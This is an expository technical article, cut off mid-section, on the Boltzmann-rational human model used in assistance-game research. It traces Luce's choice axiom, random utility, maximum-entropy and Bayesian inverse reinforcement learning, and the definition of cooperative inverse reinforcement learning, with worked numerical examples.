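# The Boltzmann-rational human model in assistance-game research

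## The noisily rational human and the choice rule behind it

The Boltzmann-rational human is a mathematical model of a person who usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the option gets worse. Many papers call it the noisily rational human. Researchers use it to infer what a person wants from what the person does.

In AI safety, the model appears most often in work on assistance games. An assistance game is a two-player game between a person and a machine in which both players score the outcome by the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals. The machine has to learn them, largely by watching. A reward function represents the goals as numbers by scoring how good each state, action or outcome is for the person. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The machine sees the results of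 the person's policy and has to infer the reward function from them, which requires a human model, an assumption about how goals produce actions. Without such an assumption, behaviour carries no information about goals, because someone who takes tea over coffee might prefer tea, might be choosing at random, or might reliably pick the worse drink.

A model that assumes people always choose what is best for them fails as soon as someone makes a mistake. Suppose a household robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that its owner prefers tea and that its owner prefers coffee. Over ten mornings the owner takes tea nine times and coffee once. A perfectly rational tea-lover would never have taken the coffee, so the tea hypothesis gets probability zero. No later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies and zero times anything is zero. The nine teas rule out the coffee hypothesis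 in the same way, which leaves the robot with no possible hypothesis.

Now let the preferred drink be worth two units of reward more than the other, and let the owner take it with probability 0.88, which is what the Boltzmann-rational model gives at a middling setting. Each tea multiplies the odds in favour of the tea hypothesis by about 7.4, and the single coffee divides them by 7.4 once. After ten mornings the odds stand at roughly nine million to one for tea. A slip costs the robot some evidence and no more. (The nine million should make a reader slightly nervous. If the house had run out of coffee on those nine mornings, a robot unaware of the fact would reach the same figure, and the owner might well prefer coffee.)

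### Luce's choice axiom

The rule is much older than its use in AI. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, published it in 1959 in *Individual choice behavior* (now in print as Luce, 2005), a book about how organisms choose from discrete, well-defined sets of alternatives. Luce derived the exponential formula from a condition on choice probabilities called the choice axiom.

Write p(a, A) for the probability that a person chooses option a when the available options are the set A. Let B be some smaller set inside A that contains a. In the version that Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, analyse, the axiom is

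p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A),

where p(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A lands somewhere in B. If the menu is tea, coffee and milk, the probability of choosing tea equals the probability of choosing some hot drink, times the probability of choosing tea when only the hot drinks are on offer. Taking the milk away rescales the other probabilities and does nothing else to them.

Fixed ratios come out in one step. Apply the axiom to tea and then to coffee, with B as the pair {tea, coffee} both times. The factor p(B, A) is the same in both equations, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

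p(tea, A) / p(coffee, A) = p(tea, B) / p(coffee, B).

The odds of tea against coffee are therefore the same on every menu that has both. Next, pick any option as a yardstick, say milk, and let v(a) be the odds of a against milk when those two are the only choices. The odds of tea against coffee must then be v(tea)/v(coffee). Since the probabilities on a menu have to sum to one,

p(a, A) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over every b in A).

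The numbers v are unique up to multiplication by a constant, which corresponds to the free choice of yardstick.

This argument divides by probabilities, so it needs all of them to be above zero, a separate assumption that Luce called positivity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues regard positivity as too strong for choice theory, because it gives even plainly dominated options some chance of being chosen. They show that without positivity, the axiom also allows for someone who always chooses a best option and randomises only to break ties. The noise in the noisily rational human therefore comes from positivity rather than from the axiom alone. But positivity is useful for a machine that infers a person's goal from behaviour, because it keeps a single mistake from ruling out the true goal.

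Every positive number is the exponential of something, so one can write v(a) = exp(α(a)) without assuming anything further. The real assumption arrives when a researcher sets α(a) equal to β times the reward of a:

p(a, A) = exp(β r(a)) / (sum of exp(β r(b)) over every b in A).

This is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow reward. For three options with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at β = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the third row below.

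| β | reward 2 | reward 1 | reward 0 | average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 1.99 |

At β = 0, the person ignores reward. As β grows without limit, the person becomes the perfect maximiser again. At β = 5, a machine would already assign the worst option a probability of only 1 in 22,000.

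Two properties of the formula matter when inferring rewards from choices. First, only differences in reward affect the probabilities, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by exp(β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. Second, β and the reward enter only as a product. A person with β = 1 and rewards 2, 1, 0 has the same choice probabilities as a person with β = 2 and rewards 1, 0.5, 0, so a researcher cannot tell from such choices whether someone is careless but cares a lot, or careful but cares less. Researchers usually fix β by hand or fix the scale of the rewards.

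In a 1977 passage quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, Luce attributed the axiom's lasting influence to its use "as a canon of probabilistic rationality", meaning a standard of consistency for people who choose with some randomness. The axiom constrains how a person's choices on one menu relate to their choices on another, without specifying the mental process that produces them.

### Noise in the utilities

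An older theory in psychology did describe the mental process behind a choice. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object produces an inner response, made up of a fixed value plus random noise, and that a person picks the object with the highest response at that moment. He assumed that the noise was normally distributed. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce's own book contained a table showing that this theory and the axiom make almost identical predictions for choices between two objects. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley then found that the predictions match exactly, for any number of objects, if the noise follows the double exponential distribution. This distribution, now better known as the Gumbel distribution, is a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail towards high values.

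The proof shows where the exponentials come from. Suppose the person chooses the option with the largest β r(a) + g, where g is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution for each option.

1. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of a waiting time, of the sort that describes how long one waits for a radioactive atom to decay. Call the waiting time Y, so that g = −log Y.
2. Write v(a) = exp(β r(a)). The option with the largest β r(a) − log Y is the option with the largest v(a)/Y, which is the one with the smallest Y/v(a).
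3. Dividing a waiting time by v(a) speeds the clock up by that factor. Each option now has an alarm clock that rings at random at rate v(a), and the person takes the option whose clock rings first.
4. In a race between such clocks, the chance that a given one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That is Luce's formula.

On this reading, β sets the size of the noise. At β = 1, the random part of each option's momentary appeal has a standard deviation of about 1.28 units of reward, and at β = 5 it is about a quarter of a unit.

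Yellott proves that Gumbel noise is the only independent and identically distributed noise that reproduces the axiom when people choose among three or more objects. Yellott also motivates Gumbel noise with an example. If someone chooses among k identical cups of coffee, k identical cups of tea and k identical glasses of milk, it seems reasonable that the overall chance of ending up with coffee should not depend on k. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The requirement applies only when every option has the same number of copies. Copying just one option causes problems, which the last part of this section explains.

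Economists call this approach random utility, and Daniel McFadden turned it into a working statistical tool, the multinomial logit model. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) points out that the mathematics has two readings, which give identical probabilities. In the first, one person draws a fresh set of utilities on every occasion and maximises them. In the second, an experimenter draws people at random from a population in which tastes are fixed but differ from person to person, and each person chooses once without error. McFadden favoured the second reading because it agrees with the classical economic view of a rational consumer. Under that reading nobody makes mistakes, and the "noise" is the part of people's tastes that the analyst failed to measure.

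An assistance game has one person in it and treats the noise in that person's choices as error. This changes what the noise means, although the formula stays the same. Suppose a commuter takes the slow bus every Thursday because a friend rides it. An analyst modeling a population of commuters would attribute the choice to unmeasured taste. A machine that models the commuter as Boltzmann-rational and doesn't account for the friend would treat the choice as a mistake and, if it is meant to help, would try to correct it.

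The model's best-known early success comes from the population reading. In a retrospective for Access Magazine, McFadden describes forecasting the use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of all work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a choice model and predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons. It had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses. Errors that cancel do little harm to a transport planner, but they would matter much more if a machine took the fitted weights as a record of what travellers care about, because a model can predict the total well while being wrong about how much people mind walking.

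### Maximum entropy

The exponential rule also follows from the statistical principle of maximum entropy, without assuming any noise inside the person. If an observer knows only how well a person does on average, the rule gives the choice probabilities the observer should assume.

The usual motivation comes from Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time and calculating ability "satisfice", or settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. This can be modeled by supposing that the person's average reward falls short of the maximum by some amount ε. Many probability distributions over actions have that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to pick the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other choice would assume information the observer does not have. Entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures the spread.

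To maximise entropy while holding the average reward fixed and keeping the probabilities summing to one, attach a multiplier to each constraint, β for the reward and μ for the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

−log p(a) − 1 + β r(a) + μ = 0.

Solving gives p(a) = exp(β r(a)) × exp(μ − 1). The second factor is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities sum to one, so p(a) is proportional to exp(β r(a)), which is the same formula as before. Here β is the number that gives the required average reward. The last column of the table above shows that an average reward of 1.58, which is 0.42 below the best possible, corresponds to β = 1. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. If the person does worse than chance, β is negative, and the formula describes someone who tends to choose bad options.

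The example also shows how much the principle adds to the information in the average. A person who takes the best option 79 percent of the time, the worst 21 percent and the middle one never has the same average of 1.58. The entropy of that pattern is 0.52, against 0.83 for the Boltzmann probabilities, so the principle selects the Boltzmann probabilities. Yet a real person might behave this way, perhaps because the worst option looks like the best one in poor light. An observer who knows only the average has no reason to expect that pattern, though someone who has watched the person for a week may have good reason to expect it.

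The maximum-entropy derivation does not quite support the stronger claim, sometimes made, that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are the same thing. Simon's satisficer has a threshold and takes an option that clears it, whereas the derivation replaces the threshold with a condition on the average and fills in the rest by maximum entropy. If a satisficer takes the first acceptable option on a list, the choice depends on the order of the list, which does not appear in the Boltzmann formula. Maximum entropy gives a defensible default to an observer who knows very little, but it does not describe how the person decides.

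AI researchers added the step of reading the exponent as a person's goals and then designing a machine to serve them. Nobody proposed these derivations as a theory of what a person deeply values. Luce's v is a scale that summarises choices, and it need not measure anything the chooser wants. Yellott introduces the notation with an experiment in which people pick the loudest of several tones, so v would track loudness. McFadden wanted to forecast travel demand. The maximum-entropy argument takes the reward as given and describes only how choices vary around it.

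A machine will seldom have the data to check whether a person's choices satisfy Luce's axiom. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that economists and others still use the rule extensively, although its classical justifications assume observed choices from every possible menu, or from every possible pair, and real datasets typically contain neither. A machine watching one person may see choices from only one menu. Any set of positive probabilities on a single menu fits Luce's formula perfectly, because one can set each option's v equal to its probability, so testing the axiom requires choices from more than one menu.

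### Duplicate options

The axiom's central requirement is that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the worked example at β = 1, the probability of choosing the best option is 0.67 and that of choosing the worst is 0.09, which gives odds of 7.4 to 1. Removing the middle option raises the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, but the odds stay at 7.4 to 1.

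In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that Luce's rule goes wrong when two options are near-duplicates. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, to which he added the same symphony under a different conductor. In the textbook version, a commuter is indifferent between the train and a red bus, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Since the commuter does not care about colour, all three options have the same v, and Luce's rule gives each a probability of one third. The share of bus trips rises from a half to two thirds, although we would expect the train to keep its half and each bus to get a quarter. McFadden makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim.

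Near-duplicate options can cause a machine that infers rewards to get a person's preference backwards, as well as to forecast choices wrongly. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) describes a hypothetical traveller who chooses a bus over the train 60 percent of the time when there is one bus. With three buses of different colours, the traveller takes each bus 20 percent of the time and the train 40 percent. The traveller's tastes have not changed, since the total share of bus trips is still 60 percent. But a machine that assumes Luce's rule with β = 1 will infer that a bus is worth 0.41 more than the train if given only the one-bus data, and 0.69 less than the train if given only the three-bus data.

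Changing the noise from Gumbel to another distribution does not help if each option still gets its own independent draw. McFadden, building on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky, shows that the problem affects every model that computes probabilities from one score per option and ignores how similar the options are. Whether the prediction of one third each is wrong depends on what the noise represents. If it represents slips of the finger at a ticket machine with three buttons, the two bus buttons offer two separate chances to slip, and Luce's rule is reasonable. If it represents a mood, such as not feeling like sitting in traffic today, the mood affects both buses, so their noise should be correlated.

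Economists built models that allow this. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated noise, though they granted that the logit model's computational simplicity made it extremely attractive. Two years earlier, McFadden had judged models with correlated normal noise impractical to fit by standard methods with more than four alternatives, because their probabilities have no convenient formula.

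Gul and colleagues propose a repair that applies Luce's rule twice. The traveller first chooses an attribute, here "bus" with weight 3 or "train" with weight 2, and then chooses among the options that have it. With three buses, each gets 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.2 and the train gets 0.4, as required. But someone has to specify which options share an attribute, and Gul and colleagues make clear that physical resemblance cannot settle this. To a traveller who cares about colour, the red and blue buses are not duplicates. A machine would therefore need to know which differences matter to a person before it could use the person's choices to learn what matters to them. The problem grows when the options are whole trajectories, since a robot arm can reach the same cup along many nearly identical paths.

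## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Luce's rule calculates the probabilities of choices from the values of the options. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine instead observes choices and infers a reward function that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns high reward.

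IRL deals with sequences of choices, where each action affects what the person can do next. Researchers model these choices as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. Later rewards are often multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that they count for less.

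### Too many explanations

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same total reward. They called this problem degeneracy. To address it, they picked a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which can be found efficiently by linear programming.

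A reward function of zero is easy to rule out by hand, but other wrong answers are harder to spot. Suppose a householder does not care about passing through the kitchen, but a robot infers a reward function that adds five units for pushing the kitchen door and subtracts five for leaving the kitchen. On any trip that starts and ends elsewhere, the two amounts cancel, so the same behaviour is optimal under both the true and the inferred reward functions. But if the door jammed, a robot acting on the inferred function would push at it all day, gaining five units each time without ever losing any by leaving the kitchen.

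*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the general form of this ambiguity, which goes back to work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. If h assigns any number to each state, adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward of each action, where s is the current state and s′ is the next, leaves the best policy unchanged in the original environment. The same change in reward can alter the best policy in a new environment. An assistant is likely to face this problem because people want help in situations they have not already demonstrated.

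### The choice rule as a likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up looking for a single answer. Their method starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. The update needs the probability of each action under each reward function R, and Ramachandran and Amir used the exponential rule:

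P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a, R)) / (sum of exp(β Q\*(s, b, R)) over every action b).

Q\*(s, a, R) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The model uses it instead of the immediate reward because an action that earns nothing immediately may lead to large rewards later. Ramachandran and Amir wrote α for β and described it as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They justified the exponential form by saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with." They also assumed that the person's policy does not change over time, which lets the machine multiply the probabilities of separate actions.

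In a simple example of the update, a person stands at a fork where the left path leads to the kitchen and the right path to the garden. The machine assigns equal probability to two possible goals, the kitchen and the garden. Reaching the goal is worth one unit more than reaching the other place, and the machine models the person with β = 2.

1. If the goal is the kitchen, the probability of going left is exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88.
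2. If the goal is the garden, the probability of going left is 1/8.39 = 0.12.
3. Seeing the person go left therefore multiplies the odds for the kitchen by 0.88/0.12, which is exp(2), or about 7.4.
4. A second left turn brings the odds to 55 to 1, and a third to 403 to 1. A right turn divides them by 7.4.

The noise also helps rule out degenerate solutions such as a reward of zero. Under that reward, both paths have the same value, so the rule gives each a probability of one half. Going left ten times out of ten then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, compared with 0.28 under the kitchen goal. For a perfectly rational person, the zero reward would remain a valid explanation however many times they went left.

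(The posterior formula that Ramachandran and Amir print leaves out the denominator of the choice rule, although the denominator differs between reward functions. Without it, adding ten to every reward would appear to fit the data better, even though it changes no choice. The example above keeps the denominator.)

With many states there are far too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sampled them. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of reward functions in small random steps and accepts each step with a probability that depends on how well the new reward function explains the data. The samples are then averaged to estimate the average reward function. Expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is optimal for this average is the best one for an uncertain machine, provided the machine learns nothing more once it starts acting.

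Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the machine knows the person's whole policy and that policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. Choosing the widest margin, as that algorithm does, therefore amounts to assuming that most states have little or no reward.

In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither simulated expert was Boltzmann-rational. One was a learning program stopped shortly before it reached the optimum, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The result is mild evidence that the method works with imperfect experts, but both experts were close to optimal.

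### Why β has to be assumed

The factor of 7.4 matches the one for tea and coffee, where the reward gap was two and β was one, because choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and reward. As Ramachandran and Amir note, multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every Q\* by the same constant and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so more data of the same kind, including longer sequences, cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards.

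If a researcher fixes the reward gap, as in the fork example, the assumed β determines how quickly the machine's confidence grows.

| Assumed β | Odds multiplied per left turn | P(kitchen) after one left turn | P(kitchen) after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.993 | 0.9999997 |

With β = 5, the machine is almost certain after three steps, and this certainty is unjustified if the person was wandering about. A prior that limits the size of the rewards does not solve this problem, because it sets the scale by assumption.

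If β is the same in all of a person's choices, the confounding does not stop a machine from learning that the person minds hills twice as much as traffic lights. It can be a problem when a machine serves two people. Suppose one member of a household picks the warmer room 88 percent of the time and another picks it 62 percent of the time. The second may care less about warmth, or may care just as much and be less attentive to the thermostat. A robot that heats the house for whoever cares more would need to know which explanation is right, but it cannot tell from their choices alone. If a researcher knows from an outside measure what one outcome is worth to each person, that fixes the scale of the other rewards.

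### From actions to trajectories

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential rule to whole trajectories. It followed Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) in treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. The reward of a trajectory ζ is θ·f(ζ), where θ is the list of weights and f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory.

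Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward of any behaviour is the weights θ times its average feature totals. A machine that matches a driver's average motorway miles and left turns will therefore earn the same average reward as the driver, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of routes have the same averages, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy.

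The derivation follows the same steps as the one for single choices, except that the average features, Σ P(ζ) f(ζ), must equal the observed averages, where before the average reward was fixed. With one multiplier for each feature, collected in a list θ, and μ again for the sum of the probabilities, the condition for maximum entropy is

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0, so P(ζ) is proportional to exp(θ·f(ζ)).

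In the single-choice version, the observer knows the rewards, and the only multiplier is β. Here the observer knows only the features, and each feature has one multiplier, equal to its reward weight times β. Because β has no multiplier of its own, it is again confounded with the scale of the reward.

Suppose a driver has three routes home, with zero, one and two left turns, and averages 0.42 left turns per trip. At θ = 0, the three routes are equally likely and the predicted average is 1, which is too high. Lowering θ makes routes with turns less likely. At θ = −1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted average matches the driver's 0.42, so the fitting stops. With many features, the procedure raises the weight of each feature that appears more often in the driver's trips than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of each that appears less often.

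This procedure cannot get stuck at a wrong answer, because the fitting problem is convex. The log-probability of an observed trajectory is

θ·f(observed) − log (sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over every trajectory ζ).

The first term is a straight line in θ. The second derivative of the logarithm is the variance of the features under the model, which is never negative. Subtracting the logarithm therefore leaves a function that never curves upwards, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. (Statisticians usually minimise the negative of this function, so they call the problem "convex".) The argument requires a reward that is linear in θ and a deterministic environment, where actions alone decide the trajectory. It fails for Ramachandran and Amir's rule because Q\* is a maximum over plans, so its slope changes abruptly wherever a different plan becomes best.

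The number of trajectories in the sum grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination, which they give a score of 1. The score of an action is exp(reward) times the score of the state it leads to, and the score of a state is the sum of its actions' scores. The probability of an action is its score divided by the state's score. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the predicted feature averages.

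### Competing routes

The trajectory rule and the action rule can assign different probabilities for the same rewards. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory rule assigns each route a probability of one third. The action rule splits the probability equally at the first junction and again at the second, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. If the reward for one of the overlapping routes is 0.1 units higher than for the other two routes, the action rule at β = 1 assigns it only 28 percent, against 47.5 percent for the separate route. The best route is then not the most likely one, which Ziebart and colleagues consider a serious flaw.

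Whether their verdict holds depends on how different the routes are. If the two that share a road differ only in which side of a small park they pass, they are nearly the same option, like the red bus and the blue bus, and a probability of one half for the separate route looks more sensible than one third. The trajectory rule treats every route as a distinct option, however much road it shares with another. The action rule gives the better answer here only because the two similar routes split after the first junction. If all three routes split at that junction, the action rule would also give each a third.

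Ziebart and colleagues compared the rules on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They modeled the road network with more than 300,000 road segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations. The comparison included maximum margin planning, a 2006 method related to Ng and Russell's margin idea.

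| Prediction method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential rule for actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Exponential rule for trajectories | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The trajectory rule did best, but only slightly better than the action rule, and even assuming that drivers took the fastest route matched 72 percent of the distance. The two rules differed more in the probabilities they assigned. On geometric average, the trajectory rule gave the routes drivers took about 2.9 times the probability that the action rule gave them.

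Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the noise in the model includes differences in taste between drivers as well as mistakes, much as in McFadden's population reading of the logit model. This matters little for predicting traffic, but they also proposed using the weights to recommend routes, which is a form of assistance. Feature matching guarantees that an imitator will do as well as the drivers, but not that a new route chosen with the fitted weights will suit any of them. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger application of the approach, a 2024 system for Google Maps that learned 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

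The same model can be used to infer where a driver is going. For each possible destination, the machine adds up exp(θ·f) over all routes from the driver's current position to that destination, divides by the same sum over routes from the starting point, and multiplies by the destination's prior probability. Driving west makes eastern destinations harder to reach, so their ratios fall.

### Random outcomes

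The 2008 formula is exact only when each action has a single possible result. For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied exp(θ·f) by the probability of the random events along the trajectory, an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. This formula weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes, which gives lucky outcomes too much influence because the exponential grows faster than the reward.

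Suppose a person can choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a gamble that gives a prize with a reward of 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.75. The 2008 formula gives the gamble a weight of 0.25 × exp(3) + 0.75 = 5.8 and the safe action a weight of exp(1) = 2.7, so it predicts that people gamble 68 percent of the time. A choice rule based on average reward would predict 44 percent. If a real person gambles 44 percent of the time, a machine that fits the 2008 formula to that person's choices, with the other two rewards held fixed, will misinterpret an ordinary attitude to risk as a lack of interest in the prize and estimate the prize's reward at 1.7 rather than 3.

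Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by changing which entropy to maximise. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the world, which the person does not control. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's actions, given what the person has seen so far. Maximising it under the same feature-matching condition gives, with β absorbed into the reward r,

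- P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),
- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states),
- V(s) = log (sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over every action b).

The 2010 model averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, which gives 44 percent in the example. When the dynamics are deterministic, the 2008 and 2010 models are the same.

These equations use a "soft" value V in place of the value of the best action. If a state offers two equally good actions, V exceeds the value of either by log 2, about 0.69. This bonus for having options is why the shared road in the three-route example got two thirds of the probability. Whether the bonus makes sense depends on what the noise represents, a question to which economists had given an answer two decades earlier.

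### The same equations in economics and psychology

In 1987 John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, a maintenance manager who decided when to replace the engines in a city bus fleet. Rust extended McFadden's logit model to decisions with long-term consequences, which economists call dynamic discrete choice. The economist sees an engine's mileage, but the manager also sees things that aren't in the data, such as a mechanic's remark about a strange noise. Rust modeled these as Gumbel-distributed additions to the reward of each action, drawn afresh each period. Solving for the optimal decisions then gives the same choice probabilities and soft value as maximum causal entropy. Rawat and Rust call the two models "nearly isomorphic".

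In Rust's model the manager makes no mistakes, and the bonus for extra options is real because someone with two options can take whichever turns out better that day. If the noise instead represents error, a second identical road is worth nothing, but the soft value still implies that the person wants it. Rawat and Rust remark that it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Ramachandran and Amir's rule avoids the bonus by using Q\*, but it oddly models a person who makes mistakes now while planning as if they will never make another.

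The economists also studied which rewards can be inferred from the data, and the exponential rule leaves much of the ambiguity unresolved. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always fit the data perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability, which makes every V zero. Under this reward function, someone who walks to the station every morning enjoys each step and has no interest in the train. Economists usually rule out such answers by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit all the observed behaviour and still mispredict what happens after a change. They also cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant.

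Much of this work, including Ramachandran and Amir's paper and the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, does not cite Luce. Ramachandran and Amir describe their likelihood as a Boltzmann-type distribution with temperature 1/α, and Ziebart and colleagues take maximum entropy from a 1957 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Rawat and Rust also don't cite Luce, and credit the logit formula to McFadden. So the rule came into IRL largely through the language of physics, while the choice axiom and Debreu's objection about duplicates belonged to another literature.

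Cognitive scientists used a similar inference to study how people understand one another. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) that an observer works out someone's goal by asking which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to act that way. People may well interpret others as noisily rational planners even if those others are not, so evidence that observers reason this way is only indirect evidence for the Boltzmann-rational model of human behaviour.

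Later work in this tradition, which Rawat and Rust summarise, also models the person's beliefs, which may be false. Someone who walks to an empty fridge may want the milk that was there yesterday. A machine that assumes the person knows the fridge is empty would have to attribute the trip to some other reason or to noise.

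## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the human who teaches

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as if alone while a machine watches. That assumption is reasonable for a taxi driver with a GPS recorder in the car, but less so for a householder who knows a robot is learning from them and will have to live with the result. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, which it called CIRL, to cover such cases.

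"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from watching someone make their morning coffee would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes people only ever do the task, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wants the robot to learn would also explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and IRL doesn't account for this behaviour.

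### The game

A CIRL game consists of

- a set S of world states, and sets A^H and A^R of actions for the human and the robot;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
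- a discount factor γ.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The game gives no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the human gains from teaching only because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both.

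The definition does not specify how the human chooses or include a Boltzmann-rational human. In an optimal pair of policies, the human makes no mistakes, and the two players have agreed on their policies before anyone sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss noisy humans when they describe earlier IRL work. They call the models of Ramachandran and Amir and of Ziebart and colleagues "noisily expert" and class both as variations on "demonstration by expert", the assumption that the person maximises reward as if no robot existed.

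The older models therefore combine two assumptions, noise and isolation. Noise means that the person can make mistakes. Isolation means that the person's choices depend only on the value of the task, not on what the robot will learn from them. A researcher can drop either assumption and keep the other.

### Replacing two players with one planner

The general problem of solving games in which players share a reward but observe different things is NEXP-complete, and algorithms for it take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the human's only private information is θ, which never changes.

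The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich, and chop tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to the true θ. Since the coordinator wrote the rule, it knows what each human action implies about θ and can update its probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

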